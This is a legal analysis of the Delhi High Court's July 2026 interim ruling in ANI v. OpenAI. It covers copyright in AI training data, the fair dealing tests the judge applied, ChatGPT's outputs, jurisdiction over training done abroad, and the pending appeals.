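ANI sued OpenAI in November 2024, claiming that OpenAI had copied and stored ANI's articles to train the models behind ChatGPT and that ChatGPT reproduced them in its answers. In *HC summons OpenAI over ANI's copyright infringement petition*, Kakkar (2024) reported that Justice Amit Bansal declined to restrain OpenAI at the first hearing, after being told that it had put ANI's website on a blocklist that October. The judge said the matter was complex and needed a detailed hearing.

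He set four issues for that hearing and appointed two independent advisers, the advocate Adarsh Ramanujan and Professor Arul George Scaria. Six outside organisations joined the case. The Federation of Indian Publishers, the Digital News Publishers Association and the Indian Music Industry broadly supported ANI. Flux Labs AI, a generative AI start-up, and two think tanks, IGAP and the Broadband India Forum, broadly supported OpenAI. The judge heard arguments on 21 days between February 2025 and March 2026.

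On 24 July 2026 he refused the interim injunction in a 135-page judgment. His findings, all provisional, were:

| Issue | Finding |
| --- | --- |
| Does storing ANI's articles for training reproduce them? | Yes |
| Does section 52 of the Act protect that storage? | Yes, as fair dealing |
| Do ChatGPT's answers infringe ANI's copyright? | ANI had not shown that they do |
| Can an Indian court hear the case, although OpenAI's servers are in the United States? | Yes |

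Three days later the Delhi High Court corrected paragraph 80, where the judge had cited *Bartz v. Anthropic* instead of *Kadrey v. Meta*, another American case. The correction did not affect his findings.

### What OpenAI admitted

Justice Bansal accepted ANI's starting point, that storing an article electronically reproduces it, even if the developer deletes its dataset after training.

ANI had much more trouble proving that OpenAI had trained on its articles. It published every article it cited as an example after OpenAI had finished training the models in question. According to Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment*, the judge recorded training data cut-off dates of April 2022 for GPT-4 and April 2024 for GPT-4o. He found no factual basis for the training claim in ANI's pleadings, and considered fair dealing only because OpenAI admitted that it had stored ANI's works at least temporarily.

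The most important part of the ruling therefore depends on an admission. A developer that admitted nothing might have won without relying on section 52. Publishers usually cannot see what is in a training set, and the DPIIT committee's plan to shift the burden of proof to developers would help only a copyright owner who already had a prima facie case.

### The purpose test

The judge held that section 52 defines the rights of users and should be read broadly, not as a narrow exception to the owner's rights. Geist (2026), in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, traces this approach to *CCH*, a 2004 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, and to Scaria's submissions. On this reading, a developer relying on section 52(1)(a) has to pass both a purpose test and a fairness test. The Explanation on electronic storage does not protect a developer whose use is unfair.

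The listed purpose was "private or personal use, including research". ANI argued that a commercial use could not qualify. The judge disagreed, because this clause, unlike some others in section 52, does not say "non-commercial". *CCH* also supported his reading, since the Canadian court had accepted that lawyers' research for profit could be fair dealing.

He then gave "private" a wider meaning than "personal", one that could include a closed group or a company, because one of the words would be redundant if they meant the same thing. OpenAI kept the articles in a closed system where its models could process them but nobody could read or download them. He contrasted this with an earlier case against the music service Wynk, in which the defendants had made material available to third parties.

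This reasoning depends on applying the test to the stored copies rather than the product. OpenAI sells the public access to ChatGPT, but in the judge's view the copies used to build it remain private. Oddly, a non-profit that published its training set for other researchers would probably fail the test, while a company that kept its dataset secret would pass.

The judge also held that "research" includes machine learning. He relied on updating construction, the principle that courts may apply an old statute to technology that did not exist when Parliament wrote it. He found that OpenAI's use was both research and private, so it did not matter whether research must be private.

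Finally, he rejected ANI's argument that the first copy must be lawful. Based on where the commas fall in the Explanation, he decided that this condition applies only to computer programmes.

### The fairness test

Justice Bansal asked three questions of his own instead of adopting the four American fair use factors or the six factors from *CCH*. He based his questions on Article 9(2) of the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. That article allows exceptions that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

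- **Did OpenAI use the articles only for training?** ANI had shown no other use.
- **Did the use harm ANI commercially?** ANI had produced no evidence of lost market share or subscription revenue. The judge also thought that ChatGPT's answers were no substitute for ANI's articles, because on news it gives a summary or snippet and refers the reader to ANI's website.
- **Does ChatGPT serve the public interest?** He found considerable benefits in access to information, education, scientific research, translation and tools for people with disabilities.

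None of these questions concerns how much of a work the developer copied, which is a factor in American fair use law and would have counted against OpenAI. The public interest question also does little to distinguish fair developers from unfair ones, because almost any popular chatbot would pass it.

SpicyIP's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), a two-part commentary that largely welcomes the ruling, raises a different concern about public benefit. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT having a free version. If a few companies come to dominate the market, policymakers may need to decide whether to require developers to keep offering free versions or release their models' weights.

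### Why the claim about ChatGPT's answers failed

ANI said that OpenAI's models had memorised passages from its articles and could reproduce them. Its explanation was plausible. According to ANI, OpenAI admitted that models can repeat a text word for word if it appears many times in the training data, and ANI's stories appear on the websites of the many news outlets that subscribe to its service.

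But a model cannot memorise an article written after it was trained. The judge thought ChatGPT had probably found ANI's examples through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches for material relevant to a user's question and gives it to the model to use in its answer. ANI had not pleaded that retrieval infringes copyright, so the judge did not decide whether it does in general.

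The judge compared ChatGPT's answers with ANI's articles. Indian courts set aside shared facts and compare two works as a whole, not in isolated fragments. One of ANI's main examples was an interview with the mother of the javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra, which ANI had translated from Hindi. SCC Online's *Delhi HC's Threefold Test for AI Training* explains that the judge found ChatGPT had added its own wording, commentary and context, and that copyright in the quoted statements appeared to belong to the speaker, not to ANI.

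ANI had also asked ChatGPT to try to say "exactly" what the mother had said. The judge called this an adversarial prompt and contrasted it with the Munich case, where ordinary prompts had produced song lyrics. SpicyIP objected that adversarial prompts try to get round a model's safeguards, which asking for an exact quotation hardly does. The objection seems right, but accepting it might not have changed the result, because even these prompts had not produced substantial copying.

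### Training on servers in the United States

The court's power to hear the suit was fairly straightforward, because section 62(2) of the Act lets copyright owners sue where they carry on business, and ANI has its main office in Delhi. The two advisers disagreed on the much harder question of whether the Act covers training done abroad.

Scaria agreed with OpenAI that reading data from India does not bring foreign training under Indian law, and pointed out that Getty Images had not pressed its training claim against Stability AI in Britain because the training took place elsewhere. Ramanujan argued that training should be considered as a whole, including accessing data in India and sending it abroad.

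Justice Bansal accepted that the Act does not apply outside India. But in his judgment he described storage on American servers as the "terminal step" in a chain that began with access to ANI's works from India. If courts looked only at the last step, developers could evade Indian law by moving their servers. He also declined to separate the training claim from the claim about ChatGPT's answers, which users receive in India.

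This may be the weakest part of the ruling. The storage OpenAI admitted to took place in the United States. Opening a public web page is not normally an infringement, so it is unclear why doing so from abroad should bring the later copying under the Act. SpicyIP also questioned the judge's reliance on an earlier case against Telegram, which concerned whether the company had to disclose information on alleged infringers, not whether the Act covers copying abroad.

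### The balance of harm

To get an interim injunction, ANI also had to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not put right later, and that this outweighed the harm an injunction would do. ANI had offered OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million in October 2024, which the judge took as evidence that money would be an adequate remedy if ANI won at trial. He added that ANI could have blocked OpenAI's crawlers from its website but had not, and that OpenAI had itself since blocked the site.

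He thought an injunction would disrupt ChatGPT for millions of Indian users, many of whom do not pay for it, and would hold back the development of language models in India. He said building these models would not be economically viable if developers needed licences from many sources.

The point about crawlers is weaker than it looks because ANI sells its stories to other news outlets and cannot control crawlers' access to their websites. The DPIIT committee had raised the same problem with opt-outs that depend on a website's settings. ANI had asked the court to stop ChatGPT from using its articles on subscribers' sites as well as on its own.

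### Questions left open

The judge left several questions undecided:

- Whether OpenAI's models memorise ANI's work. TechnoLlama's *Llama in India* quotes him as saying that these are "disputed questions" for trial, once both sides have led evidence.
- Whether answers produced through retrieval can infringe copyright. ANI would have to plead this.
- Who owns each article. ANI had produced a sample contract with its staff, which was enough for an interim ruling.
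- Whether fair dealing covers training on pirated or paywalled works.

Commentators disagree about whether the ruling settles the question of pirated and paywalled works. SpicyIP concluded that fair dealing does not require lawful access, because the judge found no such condition in clause (a) and noted that Parliament had included one in other clauses. Intepat considered the question undecided, because ANI's articles were free to read and ANI had not accused OpenAI of using pirated copies or bypassing a paywall.

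Intepat's reading seems safer. The judge's argument about the wording would apply equally to a pirated book, but another court could find that training on pirated books is unfair. The issue had come up earlier in the case, when OpenAI's lawyer said publishers were alleging that the company had gone behind paywalls and called this a different issue from ANI's, according to Informist's *HC seeks OpenAI reply on publishers groups intervening in copyright suit*. The judge later limited the intervenors to the legal issues he had already set.

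### The appeals

ANI appealed to a Division Bench, a two-judge panel of the same court. On 15 September 2026, Justices Avneesh Jhingan and Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora asked OpenAI to respond and listed the case for 5 December. Srivastava sets out ANI's main arguments in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*.

ANI says that India has a closed list of fair dealing purposes, and that Justice Bansal stretched one of them, "private or personal use, including research", to cover large-scale commercial exploitation. He did begin with a listed purpose, and he had a good textual reason for not excluding commercial use, because the provision doesn't say "non-commercial". But that doesn't show that OpenAI's use was private. That depends on whether the appeal judges, like Justice Bansal, look only at the closed dataset, or look at the chatbot OpenAI built from it.

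ANI also argues that an injunction covering its content could hardly damage AI development, because OpenAI itself says that content is a "minuscule" part of its training data. This argument seems fairly strong for ANI's own injunction. One objection is that other publishers would soon ask for the same order, and the judge was worried about developers needing many licences, but that worry is about later cases.

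Finally, ANI asks why OpenAI pays publishers such as the Financial Times to license news content if training is fair dealing. OpenAI could reply that the licences also cover other rights, such as distributing articles, although ANI says they cover training too.

The argument matters because the judge considered whether ANI had lost subscribers or market share, but apparently did not count lost licence fees as harm. Counting them could be circular, because a publisher loses a fee only if it had a right to charge one. ANI can answer that a market for training licences already exists and that it tried to join that market with its $7.5 million offer.

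OpenAI has also challenged part of the ruling. In a 21 November filing, it asked the court to hold that the Act does not cover training on servers abroad, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Asks Delhi HC To Rule Copyright Law Cannot Cover Overseas AI* (2026). OpenAI won in July, but the finding on foreign training could expose it and other global developers to suits from Indian publishers.

*OpenAI Asks Delhi High Court to Rule Indian Copyright Law Can't Cover* (Faisal, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that merely accessing content does not breach copyright. *OpenAI反问印度法院* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, adds that OpenAI is not contesting the fair dealing finding. ANI replied that training starts with access to its website in India, so Indian law should apply. The court was due to hear the appeal on 5 December 2026.

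If ANI won its challenge on fair dealing and OpenAI won its challenge on foreign training, OpenAI would escape liability for training, but an Indian start-up that trained its model in India would not. Justice Bansal refused the injunction partly to protect such start-ups.

### The guidelines and the proposed licence

MeitY's final guidelines had described fair dealing as unavailable for commercial use or institutional research. Justice Bansal rejected the first limit outright, and his reading of "private" is hard to reconcile with the second. A university laboratory or a bank that trained a model on a closed dataset would probably pass his purpose test, but would still have to show that its use was fair.

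The ruling also makes the DPIIT committee's mandatory blanket licence harder to justify as a remedy for infringement, because fair dealing is not infringement. Parliament could still require payment, but that would give copyright owners a new right rather than make an existing one easier to enforce.

The judge's worry about the cost of licences does not directly apply to the committee's scheme, which would need only one payment to one body. Thyagarajan presented his view as differing from DPIIT's, but the committee shared his concern about separate licences. Whether the single payment would be affordable depends on the royalty rate.

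The finding on economic harm also does not settle whether creators should receive royalties. ANI failed to prove that it had lost subscribers or revenue, but that is weak evidence about harm to novelists, illustrators or musicians, whose work AI may replace more directly.

The July finding that the Act covers training on works accessed from India helps the committee, because developers would find it much harder to avoid the royalty by training abroad. OpenAI is asking the Division Bench to overturn that finding.
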